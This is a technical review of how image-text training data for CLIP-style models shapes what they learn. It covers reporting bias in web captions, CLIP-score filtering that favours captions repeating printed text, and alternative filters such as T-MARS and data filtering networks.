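Fine-tuning also raised the correlation between the model's scores and blind readers' overall ratings in the gazebo study from 0.08 to 0.29, but a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ratings. With only 68 descriptions, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.49. The paper's error margins don't include this uncertainty, because they cover only differences between training runs. For how well readers could imagine the picture, the paper's two tables give correlations of 0.29 and 0.38 for what appears to be the same model.

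The researchers also trained a second version, aiming to confine the distinction between descriptions and captions to one part of the model. They ran the model on a caption, then ran it again with some of its internal values replaced by those it had produced for a description, and trained it to give the altered run a higher score. They also did the reverse. This model scored descriptions above captions about 86% of the time and kept more of its ability on the food photographs, but its correlation with blind readers' overall ratings was only 0.20. The team could also examine how each word affected whether the model treated a text as a description, separately from how well the text matched the image. Hendrix's name raised the overall score but shifted the model away from treating the text as a description.

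Wikipedia's captions contain more names than its descriptions do. But the blind people interviewed in 2020 wanted to know who was in a news photograph, and the description of Hendrix would be much less informative without his name. Training on *Concadia* teaches a model how Wikipedia's editors tend to write descriptions, which only partly matches what blind readers need.

The fine-tuning also left out the article around each image, so the model would still give the gazebo text the same score in both articles. In the earlier study, Kreiss and colleagues had tried to fix this without any training, by changing the formula to add two scores: how closely a description matched the article, and how closely it matched what the image added to the article. The correlation with blind readers' overall ratings rose from 0.075 to 0.201. Purpose and context each seem to account for part of what the plain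 CLIP score misses, so an obvious next step would be a metric that uses both.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 49.4% test on models from 2025 or 2026, so the result covers only one small model from 2021. Newer CLIP models are better graders in general. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) found that the more powerful ones could match or surpass complex systems built specifically to evaluate captions. But a grader can improve at spotting errors without learning what a text is for. The closest recent evidence is a study by An and colleagues of model-written descriptions, cited in *CANVAS* (2026). Automatic metrics in that study also captured blind and low-vision participants' preferences only weakly.

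Dataset builders still use CLIP score to check the quality of captions. *MIRCaps* (2026) reports an average of 28.56 for over 1.1 million image-text pairs, on a scale that multiplies the similarity by 100. People also checked whether the captions covered objects, colours, actions and surroundings. These checks are reasonable for a dataset meant to teach a model what is in a picture, but they would not show whether a caption could replace the picture on a particular page.

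### Is scraped alt text description data?

*Concadia* classes Conceptual Captions and Conceptual 12M as description datasets based on the official purpose of alt text. The web audits found product listings, slide text and copied gallery captions in alt text fields, which is evidence against that classification.

*Concadia* treats another dataset, Im2Text, in a way that makes the classification harder to defend. Im2Text contains a million Flickr images with the text that users posted beside them. Kreiss and colleagues do not classify it as either a description or a caption dataset, partly because the text also serves image search. Alt text serves image search too, as Google tells website owners, so by the same standard scraped alt text should also be left unclassified. Two of the *Concadia* researchers, Kreiss and Potts, later co-wrote the fine-tuning paper with Zur. It opens by listing commentary,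 identification and search among the purposes of text that accompanies images online.

The original classification has some merit. The creators of Conceptual Captions filtered it heavily and replaced names with general words, so the remaining captions probably read more like descriptions than raw alt text does. That argument is weaker for Conceptual 12M, which has looser filters, and weaker still for LAION-5B, which *Concadia* doesn't classify. Even specialists don't always write informative alt text, though its official purpose is to describe the image. *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026) cites an audit of research papers on accessibility and human-computer interaction, in which around half of the figures with alt text had uninformative descriptions.

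Researchers could take a random sample of scraped alt texts, show raters the original pages, and ask which texts could stand in for their images. A classifier trained on *Concadia* could make a rougher version of this judgment for many more texts, but it would be trained only on Wikipedia text and would have no category for a product title.

Even a dataset made up entirely of good alt text would have a problem, because writers choose their words to suit a page and most datasets discard the page. A developer who scraped the gazebo photograph from both articles would have one text about a roof and another about a sculpture, with no information for the model about why each writer left out the rest.

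## What training takes from text that says too little or too much

Almost every label leaves out most of what its picture shows. Wikipedia's editors, for example, described their banana photograph as showing "several bunches" and did not say how many. Many labels also state things that nobody could work out from the picture, such as a price. The effect on a model depends partly on the training objective, because contrastive and generative training reward different uses of the same label.

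### What each objective rewards

Suppose a contrastive model has to match an image $i$ with one of $N$ texts. One text came with the image, and the others came with other images, so they amount to random draws from all the labels. Let $p(t)$ be how often people write text $t$ overall, and $p(t \mid i)$ how often they write it beside an image like $i$. If text $k$ is the right one, the probability of drawing this set of texts is $p(t_k \mid i)$ multiplied by $p(t_m)$ for each of the other texts. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that text $k$ is the right one:

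$$P(k) = \frac{r_k}{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_N}, \qquad r_k = \frac{p(t_k \mid i)}{p(t_k)}$$

The share in the contrastive loss has the same form, with $e^{s/\tau}$ in place of $r$. On average the loss is lowest when the model's shares equal the true probabilities, so the ideal score is

$$\frac{s}{\tau} = \log \frac{p(t \mid i)}{p(t)} + \text{constant}$$

Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, restate this result from earlier work. They add that mutual information, the average of the log ratio over true pairs, limits how much the model can gain from training. With base-2 logarithms, it is the number of bits a label carries about its image, where one bit halves the possibilities.

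In generative training, the loss on a label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The average loss is lowest when the model reproduces $p(t \mid i)$, including how often writers mention a thing. The contrastive ideal divides $p(t \mid i)$ by $p(t)$, which corrects for that habit because a text that people write beside everything also has a high $p(t)$.

### A count in one label out of twenty

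Imagine a web on which every picture shows bananas, dogs, cups or chairs, in a group of two, three, four or five. All sixteen combinations are equally common. Every label names the object, and 5% of labels also give the number, regardless of what the picture shows. (Real labels give it less often: Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, put the share that state a visible count at 1.7% in one large LAION dataset.)

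Naming the object reduces four possibilities to one, which provides two bits of information. Giving the number also provides two bits, but only 5% of labels do it, so it adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 bits. On average, a label carries 2.1 bits about the image.

For a picture of three bananas, the table compares a model that has learned everything it can from the labels with one that recognises objects but can't count. The scores are in bits, with the constant set to zero.

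| Text | Generative probability, ideal model | Generative probability, model that can't count | Contrastive score, ideal model | Contrastive score, model that can't count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bananas" | 95% | 95% | 2 | 2 |
| "three bananas" | 5% | 1.25% | 4 | 2 |
| "two bananas" | 0% | 1.25% | minus infinity | 2 |
| "dogs" | 0% | 0% | minus infinity | minus infinity |

The ideal contrastive model scores "three bananas" above "bananas", although people write "bananas" 19 times as often. But a model that can't count still captures 2 of the 2.1 bits in contrastive training. In generative training, its average loss is about 0.39 bits, against 0.29 for the ideal model, which still has some loss because it can't predict whether a particular writer will give the number. Under either objective, a model gains only 0.1 bits from learning to count, a twentieth of what it gains from learning the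 objects.

Such a small reward slows learning but doesn't prevent it. Nineteen labels in twenty have no number in them, so a model needs about twenty times as many pictures to get the same number of useful examples. A dataset the size of CLIP's, with 400 million pairs, would still contain 20 million labels with a number. Being able to count never increases a model's loss, and a model can't reach the lowest possible loss without it.

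Counting helps a model less on the real web, which has many more kinds of object. If there were 10,000 kinds instead of four, a batch of 32,768 pairs would contain only about three pictures of bananas. Recognising the object would rule out nearly all the wrong matches, and counting could help only with the few that remained. Other details, such as the colour of the background, could often rule those out instead.

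A real CLIP model can't reach the ideal score anyway, because cosine similarity is bounded and no text can score minus infinity. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a review of the theory, cites a proof that embeddings of a fixed length can't represent the ideal scores exactly once the pattern of scores is complex enough, a condition it states in terms of the rank of the score matrix. Uesaka and colleagues describe a related difficulty. A photograph of poodles should match both "a photo of dogs" and "a photo of poodles", but the model has only one point to represent each image or text. They propose using a weighted set of points instead. Because an embedding has limited room, training should favor whatever information lowers the loss most, which in the example is the object.

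### Knowing the number and stating it

The ideal generative model is always right when it gives the number of bananas in a picture, but it does so in only 5% of its captions, so a reader might wrongly conclude that it can't count. The model that can't count gives a number equally often, but is right only a quarter of the time. Developers often have a model output only its most probable caption. If these two models did that, neither would ever give a number, and their captions would be identical.

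To tell the two models apart, a tester has to make each one choose between captions that give different numbers. The ideal model gives "three bananas" a probability of 5% and "two bananas" 0%, while the other model gives each 1.25%. A model that cannot detect the number needs different training, but one that detects it and leaves it out may only need a different method of generating text.

Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions*, changed how a captioning model chose its words. They had fine-tuned the model on COCO's captions, hiding the image half of the time so that it also learned how common each text was without one. They then had it favour texts with a high value of

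$$p(t) \left( \frac{p(t \mid i)}{p(t)} \right)^{\gamma}$$

The ratio in brackets is the one from the contrastive ideal. When $\gamma$ is 1, the formula reduces to $p(t \mid i)$ and the model captions as usual. Larger values favour texts that fit this image better than they fit other images. In the banana example, the formula applied to whole labels would rank "three bananas" first once $\gamma$ exceeded about 3.1.

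At the ordinary setting of $\gamma$, the model called one vehicle a "car", as the human caption did, and at higher settings it called it a "station wagon". Some "birds" became "crested cranes" when $\gamma$ was 2. At that value, CLIP could find the right image from the caption 44.6% of the time, up from 26.5%, but a standard measure of agreement with human captions fell from 126.1 to 78.6. The weights were the same at every setting, so the model must already have been able to distinguish cranes from other birds, but had learned that people call them birds. When $\gamma$ was 3, the captions became visibly less grammatical. Better retrieval by CLIP also doesn't show that every added detail is true.

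In another experiment, Kornblith and colleagues combined the predictions of a captioning model trained only on lightly filtered web data with those of a language model given 20 COCO captions but no images. The score for agreement with COCO's human captions rose from 21.8 to 57.4. Since the language model had no information about the pictures, much of the web-trained model's low score must have come from its wording rather than from what it could recognise.

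Dividing by $p(t)$ can also help a generative model choose between given texts. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, give the example of people posing in a kitchen. "People are cooking in a kitchen" is a more likely sentence in general, so a model may choose it even when the picture shows people posing. The researchers estimated $p(t)$ by showing the model images of random noise, and found that dividing by it, fully or in part, improved accuracy on several benchmarks without retraining. They also found that, on some benchmarks, a language model given no image could often pick the right caption because the wrong ones were scrambled sentences. A good score on such a benchmark is not evidence that a model can see the relation being tested.

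In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015), the researchers built the distinction into the model itself. Their example also involves bananas: people call a yellow scooter yellow, but rarely say so of a banana, because bananas usually are. For each word they trained one classifier to estimate whether the thing was present and another to estimate whether a writer would mention it:

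$$P(\text{mentioned} \mid i) = P(\text{mentioned} \mid \text{present}, i)\,P(\text{present} \mid i) + P(\text{mentioned} \mid \text{absent}, i)\,P(\text{absent} \mid i)$$

The combined model predicted which of 1,000 common words from COCO's captions people would use. Its average precision was 36.3%, compared with 34.0% for the same kind of model without the split. On Flickr tags, it doubled the baseline's performance.

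However, labels alone can't separate how often something is present from how often people mention it when it is. If people mention yellow for 5% of a certain kind of picture, yellow may be in all of the pictures and rarely mentioned, or in only 5% of them and always mentioned. Misra and colleagues started training on the assumption that people mention whatever is present, and relaxed it later. Their results suggest that this works reasonably well for common words. For something that writers almost never mention, a developer would need other evidence, such as pictures with complete labels.

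A more recent approach, *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (Jia, Dong and colleagues, 2026), rewards a model directly for saying more. It uses the model's caption as a search query and gives a higher reward when the images found resemble one another and the original picture. Rewarding text for identifying the picture, rather than for matching what a person would write, is closer to the contrastive ideal. It still would not teach a model which details a reader needs.

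### What models keep when labels leave things out

Contrastive models are often better at recognising objects than attributes such as colour or texture. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) traces a bias towards objects to what it calls information imbalance, meaning that an image contains far more information than its caption. Because the image encoder has no access to the caption, it can best match the two by giving most weight to whatever captions usually mention.

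Schrodi and colleagues counted the words in the English part of LAION-5B and found that attributes are mentioned more often than objects, so the effect isn't due to object words being more common. They argue that it depends on how often a caption mentions something *when it is in the picture*. "Black" may be a very common word on the web even if most people who post a picture of something black don't mention its colour.

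They tested this on artificial images of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. They trained five models, each on captions that always mentioned one chosen factor and only sometimes mentioned the others. Each model became biased towards that factor, even when it was colour or thickness instead of the digit. In another test, every caption named the digit, and the researchers varied how many other factors it listed. When the captions listed more factors, the bias towards the digit shrank and accuracy improved, although the images stayed the same.

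For a more realistic test, they trained CLIP models on Conceptual 12M with full captions, or with half or three quarters of each caption deleted. The model trained on full captions was better at retrieving the right text than the one trained on half-length captions. This is weaker evidence about writers' habits, because cutting a caption can remove the object's name, which a writer would probably have kept.

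Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 existing models and found no clear relation between a model's bias towards objects and how well it handles attributes. Models that were better at objects tended to be better at attributes too. This fits the banana example, in which a stronger model or a larger dataset should eventually gain the small reward for learning attributes.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, prove a theorem about an idealised form of contrastive training, which pushes the two embeddings of each pair to be identical while spreading all the embeddings out. At the optimum, the embeddings depend only on facts that the text always states correctly. They don't encode facts that the text always omits or sometimes replaces at random, even if the model is trained on more data of the same kind.

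The banana example does not contradict the theorem, because the two make different assumptions. The theorem assumes that, apart from random errors, a fact is either always omitted or always included. In the example, the count is right in 5% of labels and missing from the rest, and it still has value under the ordinary contrastive loss. Cai and colleagues also say that their objective and the ordinary loss need not have the same optimum. The ordinary loss rewards any information, even from unreliable labels.

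Their experiments used losses closer to the ordinary one. In simulations with ten independent facts about each image, a small network given the image embedding could recover the facts included in the text almost perfectly, but the omitted ones hardly at all. When facts were correlated, the network could partly recover some of the omitted ones. Similarly, a model whose labels never give the colour of bananas might still predict yellow from the fruit.

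They also trained models on photographs of simple objects with captions generated from templates. In some runs they replaced facts such as shape or size with random values 90% of the time, and the models then learned little about those facts. With four possible values, a label randomized this way would still carry about 0.02 bits out of 2. In a training run of ordinary length, the reward for learning from so little information could look much like no reward, so the result doesn't show whether the models exclude such facts or learn them very slowly.

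Real CLIP models appear to keep more than the theorem allows. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tests whether CLIP matches colours to the right objects. Given an image of simple shapes and two texts with the colours swapped, CLIP chose the correct text 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. But a simple classifier trained on the image embeddings alone named the colour of a given object correctly 96% of the time, where guessing among eight colours would give 12%. The researchers held out some combinations of colour and object for the test, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising them.

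The image encoder had therefore recorded the colours correctly, but the comparison with the text didn't use that information. Training on web captions rarely requires it to, because a batch is unlikely to contain the same caption with its colours swapped. Koishigarina and colleagues made swapped captions and trained a single linear transformation of the text embeddings on them, which substantially improved matching on several benchmarks without changing the encoders. Besides lacking information or leaving it unstated, a model can thus score poorly on matching because it fails to connect the information with the words.

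Some evidence suggests that generative models do lose visual detail. *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) argues that training only on text output leads a model to discard visual information it doesn't need to produce the text. In the later layers of such models, the representations of different parts of an image become increasingly similar. This doesn't quite prove that the detail is lost, because earlier layers may already have passed the useful information on to the text.

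Omission can also affect what a model learns about general terms. A writer who labels a picture "dalmatian" seldom adds "dog". If the pictures captioned "dog" are mostly of dalmatians, the model's average picture of a dog shifts towards dalmatians. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) gives conditions under which a hierarchy of concepts still carries over between text and images despite such imbalances. The guarantee holds for small biases, but the hierarchy failed to carry over in experiments that greatly increased the bias by shuffling which images went with each caption.

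### Names, places and prices

Now suppose that every label in the banana example also ends with one of four prices, chosen independently of the picture. Since $p(\text{price} \mid i)$ equals $p(\text{price})$, their ratio is 1 and the price adds nothing to the ideal contrastive score. A contrastive model can learn to ignore it. The ideal generative model would end every caption with a price, which would be right a quarter of the time. Leaving the price out would raise the model's loss, because every label includes one.

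Names are harder for a model to learn than common objects, but easier than random prices. Jimi Hendrix's name recurs beside many pictures of him, so a model of either kind can learn to associate the name with his appearance. A name that occurs beside only one picture doesn't help a model interpret new pictures, although a large model may memorise the pair. Similarly, a model might learn to recognise the volcano Taapaca from enough photographs of it, but not a village that appears once.

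If captions for similar pictures almost always name the person, a generative model trained on them will give a name even to someone it can't identify. Suppose ten names are equally likely given the picture. A model that fits the captions perfectly will pick one of the ten and be wrong nine times out of ten. "A man with a guitar" would be accurate, but it has a low probability if people seldom write that beside a concert photograph. The training objective favors this kind of invented detail, so fitting the captions better would not remove it. More data would help only if it included more pictures of the same person.

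Sharma and Soricut and their colleagues made an early response to this problem by replacing names in Conceptual Captions with general terms. A model trained on those captions was not trained to guess names, but it also could not learn the ones that recur. Replacing only names that are rare in the dataset would be a compromise, but it would treat famous people differently from everyone else.

### The case for loose labels

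Vague labels have an advantage when developers use them to choose images. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2023) recreated the ImageNet recognition test by searching the captions of LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller relative of LAION-5B. For each category, the researchers selected images whose captions contained the category's name and were close in meaning to its definition. They ignored what the images looked like, except to remove those with the name printed in them. This produced 822,000 images in 915 categories.

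Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the new images. These images were apparently no harder in themselves, since CLIP's accuracy differed by only about 2% between the two sets (though CLIP had also helped to select the texts). But they were more varied, and in almost two thirds of the categories they resembled one another significantly less than ImageNet's did.

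Shirali and Hardt explain this by treating the caption as a bottleneck. Someone who selects a picture because its caption includes the word "bananas" knows nothing else about it, so they can't favour a particular lighting, angle or number of bananas. The people who checked ImageNet's candidates saw the pictures and could reject unusual ones. In a later version of ImageNet's test set, the images that more checkers had agreed on were also more similar to each other.

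Shirali and Hardt (2025) added a reverse test to the published version of the paper. They selected images from LAION again, but also required the image itself to be similar to the category, as measured by CLIP. As they relied more on the image and less on the text, the selected images became less varied, eventually less varied than ImageNet's.

The argument depends on writers leaving out details regardless of what the picture shows, as they do with the number of bananas in the example. If people gave the number only when it was unusual, pictures captioned simply "bananas" would include too few with unusual numbers. The argument also covers only the choice of images, and a vague caption may still be poor at teaching a model what they show. A search for "bananas" can return pictures with every number of bananas, but that caption teaches a model nothing about numbers.

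Cai and colleagues give a separate reason for leaving details out of text. A model that has not learned to rely on a feature of the images may cope better if that feature changes between training and use. In their simulations, leaving such features out of the text improved classification after the change, but including more facts gave better results when conditions stayed the same. A developer would have to know in advance which features were going to change, and web writers omit details for other reasons.

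Longer labels can make contrastive training worse. *TIPSv2* (2026) trained a vision-language model on detailed captions written by another model. In early experiments, these captions did worse on their own than simpler ones because the extra detail made it too easy to pick out the right text. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, about 15 bits are enough to single out one text, since 2¹⁵ is 32,768. If a caption carries 40 bits, a model can ignore most of them and still match it correctly. Alternating at random between detailed and simple captions gave better results.

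Developers who want variety could therefore select images by their text and then write fuller labels for the ones they keep. However, LAION's builders had removed every pair with a CLIP score below 0.3 before Shirali and Hardt ran their search, so the images in LAION-400M were not selected by text alone.

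## How filtering by similarity favours text printed in images

Most builders of large public image-text datasets have adopted some form of the filter that LAION used early on with a cut-off of 0.3. They score every scraped pair with an existing CLIP model and keep only the pairs that score well. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, still names LAION's filtered datasets as the most common choice for groups that want to reproduce CLIP. The filter removes much useless text, but it also favours parrot captions, which repeat words printed inside the image.

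### The filter step by step

To build LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues extracted the image tags with alt text from Common Crawl's records, detected the language of each text, and downloaded the images. They dropped texts shorter than five characters, image files smaller than 5 kilobytes, and redundant or potentially malicious images. They then computed the cosine similarity between the image and text in each remaining pair, using one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models for English and a multilingual version for the rest. They kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26.

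CLIP scores rarely go much higher than these cut-offs, although the measure can reach 1. Buschek and Thorp found only 22,645 pairs above 0.5 in LAION-5B. If LAION had raised the cut-off by 0.01, the dataset would have lost 937,489,831 pairs, or 16% of the total.

There is fairly little justification for the choice of similarity threshold. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) report that they picked 0.3 for the earlier dataset after "human inspections", but they give no details. For LAION-5B, according to Buschek and Thorp, the developers trained a model on samples and compared it against benchmarks such as ImageNet. Neither method tests whether a text could replace its image on a web page. ImageNet in particular favours labels that name the main object.

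The filter does improve benchmark scores. Gadre and colleagues tried many cut-offs on DataComp's pool and got the best results by keeping the top 30% of pairs. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% to 76.4% in the largest version of the contest, with 12.8 billion pairs, and from 17.6% to 27.3% in a version with 128 million pairs. Random subsets of the pool never did better than the whole pool, so the benefit comes from which pairs the filter keeps, not from the smaller size.

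### One model choosing another's labels

A CLIP filter keeps the image-text pairs an earlier CLIP model scores as similar. If a label is accurate but uses a name or language the earlier model never learned, the pair will probably score low and be left out of the next model's training data. OpenAI has kept the earlier model's training data secret, so nobody outside the company can check what it learned from.

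Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, point out that a dataset chosen this way inherits the filter's limitations as well as its abilities. They cite evidence that OpenAI's CLIP is worse at retrieving recent material, a weakness that a filter based on it could pass on to the dataset. They also object that comparisons of filtered and unfiltered data usually leave out the 400 million pairs on which OpenAI trained the filter, so some of the gain may come from reusing that model's knowledge.

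A CLIP model can surpass the one used to filter its training data. Models trained on DataComp-1B classify more ImageNet photographs correctly than the OpenAI model that helped select the data. But they could still have inherited a bias that ImageNet doesn't test, such as a preference for printed words.

### Why printed words score well

The ideal contrastive score, the logarithm of $p(t \mid i)/p(t)$, is very high for a parrot caption, which repeats text printed in the image. Suppose software fills in a slide's alt text with the slide's own words, and only one label in a billion has that exact text. The text is almost certain given the image, so the ratio is about a billion and the score is about 30 bits.

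A careful description of a photograph might be equally rare on the web. Its author could have described the scene in many other ways, so the probability of those exact words given the image might be only one in 100,000. The ratio is then 10,000, or about 13 bits. Although the description may be perfect, it scores lower because the picture doesn't determine its wording. Even an ideal CLIP model would therefore favour parrot captions.

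For their audit, Buschek and Thorp looked at pairs in LAION-5B with CLIP scores above 0.46. As expected, most of the images contained text that matched the alt text.

### Parrot captions in LAION-2B

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how common such labels are in LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. They ran text-recognition software on 1.99 billion images and found text in 54.6% of them. In 61% of the images with text (663.6 million out of 1,083.9 million), the label shared at least one word with the text in the image. The paper's introduction gives this share as "over 90%", which doesn't match the counts in the paper's table.

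On these counts, a third of all the labels in LAION-2B are parrot captions. The definition is broad, since one shared word is enough, and many of the labels share only a few. On the other hand, the software misreads or misses some printed words. About 15% of the words in LAION-2B's labels exactly match words printed in the images, or 30% if near matches count too.

To find out how much printed text contributes to CLIP scores, Lin and colleagues erased it from the images and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. They then scored the altered images against the same labels, using the OpenAI model that LAION had used as its filter.

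| Image | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| No printed text | 0.322 |
| Printed text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| Printed text, with areas of the same kind erased at random | 0.326 |
| Printed text, with all text erased | 0.297 |

The random version shows that damage to the picture accounts for about a quarter of the drop. The rest comes from losing the words. The mean score without text, 0.297, is still above LAION's cut-off of 0.28, so a typical pair with printed text didn't need the text to pass. For the many pairs closer to the cut-off, the text would have determined whether they passed. In some images the printed text lowered the score, for example when it was a watermark unrelated to the label.

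These findings don't directly show how much the filter raised the share of parrot captions, because every pair in LAION-2B had already passed it. For comparison, Lin and colleagues examined Conceptual 12M, which was filtered by rules instead of CLIP. They found that 37% of its images contained text and only 6% of label words matched that text exactly, compared with 15% in LAION-2B. This difference is consistent with CLIP filtering favouring parrot captions, but Conceptual 12M's rules may also have removed some. Measuring the same pool before and after filtering would give a clearer answer.

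Models can also learn to read from unfiltered web data. Lin and colleagues printed single words on blank backgrounds and used various CLIP models to score the similarity between each image and its word. The average was 0.317 for OpenAI's model and 0.368 for a model trained on LAION-2B, which suggests that the tendency to match printed text with captions grew stronger from one generation to the next. But a model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs from DataComp scored 0.338, also higher than OpenAI's. (Similarities from different models are not strictly on the same scale.) The filter seems to strengthen a tendency that models already learn from web labels.

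### What parrot captions do to recognition

Lin and colleagues then trained CLIP models on different selections from LAION-2B. With 12 million image-caption pairs and a ResNet-50, a common type of image encoder, ImageNet accuracy was 36.0% when the pairs were selected at random, 40.9% when none of the images contained printed text, and 12.9% when all of them did.

The last figure could mean that book covers and advertisements contain fewer of the animals and objects in ImageNet. Another experiment, with 3 million pairs, suggests that the labels matter more. When every image contained text but no label repeated any of it, accuracy was 19.3%, close to the 20.4% for a random selection. When every word of the label was printed in the image, accuracy was 1.2%. The images in these two groups may still differ in other ways, and labels made up entirely of words printed in the image tend to be shorter.

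When a caption only repeats text printed in the image (a full parrot caption), a model can match the two by reading, without learning what anything in the picture looks like. If an advertisement for bananas contains the words "Cavendish bananas" and its caption is the same two words, the fruit itself is little help in picking out the right caption. The contrastive loss therefore does little to teach the model the fruit's shape from that pair.

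One experiment grouped image-text pairs by how much their CLIP score changed when the text in the image was erased. Pairs whose score rose had an average CLIP score of 0.319, and a model trained on them reached 18.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had a higher average score of 0.376, but the model trained on them reached only 0.9%. Among these pairs, a higher score went with much worse training data. This is consistent with Gadre and colleagues' finding that CLIP filtering helps overall, because the lowest-scoring part of a raw web pool contains many labels unrelated to their images.

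### When the model needs to read

A parrot caption, which repeats the words printed in an image, is often what the page's author should have written. Under the HTML standard, the alt text for an image of lettering should repeat the words, and the blind people whom Stangl, Morris and Gurari interviewed wanted to know about printed words on every kind of site. A vision-language model that can't read a sign or a medicine label would be much less useful to blind people.

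Lin and colleagues tested this with BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images and write captions for them. They trained versions of it on 3 million image-text pairs each, then fine-tuned them for each task. Question scores are the percentage of correct answers, and caption scores measure agreement with captions written by people.

| Pairs used for the first stage of training | Questions about photographs | Questions that need reading | Captions for photographs | Captions that need reading |
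|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.1 | 15.4 | 115.6 | 53.7 |
| Images without text | 71.2 | 13.7 | 116.2 | 41.5 |
| Only images with text | 68.9 | 19.1 | 108.9 | 92.1 |

Training BLIP only on images with text greatly improved its captions for images whose text it had to read, and lowered its other results relatively little. The drop was much smaller than in the ImageNet tests, probably because fine-tuning then let BLIP learn from labels written for the task. But training on the pairs whose similarity scores depended most on printed text lowered BLIP's results on ordinary photographs, and its reading results were also below their peak.

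Whether parrot captions are bad labels therefore depends on what the developer wants the model to learn. They are poor for teaching it to recognise bananas, but useful for teaching it to read the sign above them. A CLIP score can't help a developer balance the two aims, because it combines how well a caption matches the objects and how well it matches the printed text in a single number.

### Scoring the picture without its words

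Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, designed a filter to separate images whose captions match the visible scene from those whose captions match only the printed text. They first sorted 500 image-caption pairs from LAION by hand. In 46.7% of the pairs, the caption matched the scene and the image contained no text. In another 9.8%, the caption matched the scene but the image contained unrelated text. Both the scene and the text matched the caption in 19.1%, as with a bottle of wine that has "vintage" on it. Only the text matched in 20.7%, as on many book covers, and neither matched in the remaining 3.7%.

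T-MARS finds the text in each image, paints over it with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, and computes the CLIP score of the altered image with the original label. It then discards the lowest-scoring half of the pairs. Training uses the original images, with their text intact. The method needs about a tenth of the computation required to check whether the printed words match the label, because the software only has to find text, not read it.

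Among the 500 pairs, the filter removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text matched. It also removed 50 of the 96 in which both the text and the scene matched, and 76 of the 234 that had a matching scene and no text. Some of these losses result from discarding exactly half of the pairs, and others from CLIP's errors.

The losses matter because pairs whose captions match both the scene and the printed text are useful. In a controlled experiment, Maini and colleagues added different types of image-caption pair to a small training set. Images with a relevant scene helped about equally whether they had matching text, unrelated text or none. Images in which only the text matched the caption did as much harm as wrong labels. Removing every image with text, as Lin and colleagues did to build a less biased version of LAION, therefore discards useful examples.

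T-MARS still did better than a plain CLIP filter. A CLIP filter had already removed the worst pairs from LAION, and a ResNet-50 trained on a sample of 64 million of the remaining pairs reached 26.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Keeping only the half of the sample with the highest CLIP scores lowered accuracy slightly, to 25.7%, while filtering with T-MARS raised it to 32.5%.

### Filters trained for the job

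Other researchers changed the scoring model. Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) found in *Data Filtering Networks* that a CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict how well it filtered data. A model with 30% lower accuracy than OpenAI's could select equally good training data. Using each new CLIP model to choose training data for the next may therefore not produce better models.

The filter's own training data mattered more. Fang and colleagues trained filters on Conceptual 12M and gradually replaced its pairs with unfiltered ones from the web. Even a small share of unfiltered data sharply reduced the quality of the selections. Their best filter was OpenAI's CLIP, trained further on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, then fine-tuned on COCO, captioned Flickr photographs and ImageNet. They used it to select the top 15% of DataComp's largest pool. A model trained on that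 selection reached 81.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for one trained on DataComp-1B.

The filters below all selected from DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, and the resulting models had the same design and training budget.

| Filter | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| LAION-2B's rules | 23.0% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 27.3% |
| CLIP score, plus similarity to ImageNet's images | 29.7% |
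| T-MARS | 33.0% |
| Data filtering network | 37.1% |

ImageNet is not an independent test of these filters. Gadre and colleagues used its images to choose which clusters of web images to keep, and Fang and colleagues fine-tuned their filter on it. Both approaches also improved the average score over 38 tests, so the gains are not confined to ImageNet, but most of those tests measure how well a model recognises what is in an image. A filter that did well on them could still discard labels that help a model read text in images or describe the details that blind readers want.

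By 2025, developers were using data filtering networks to supply the base data for new models. *MobileCLIP2* (2025), for example, replaced DataComp-1B with a dataset that Fang and colleagues' filter had selected, and gained up to 1.4% in accuracy. The older method has nevertheless been hard to displace. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) tried selecting pairs by how informative their text was, and concluded that this did not beat plain CLIP scores. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), a coding agent writes and revises its own filters for DataComp, and the baseline for comparison is still the top 30% by CLIP score. (Only 8.77 million of the 12.8 million pairs in DataComp's smallest pool were still available for that work, because links had stopped working.)

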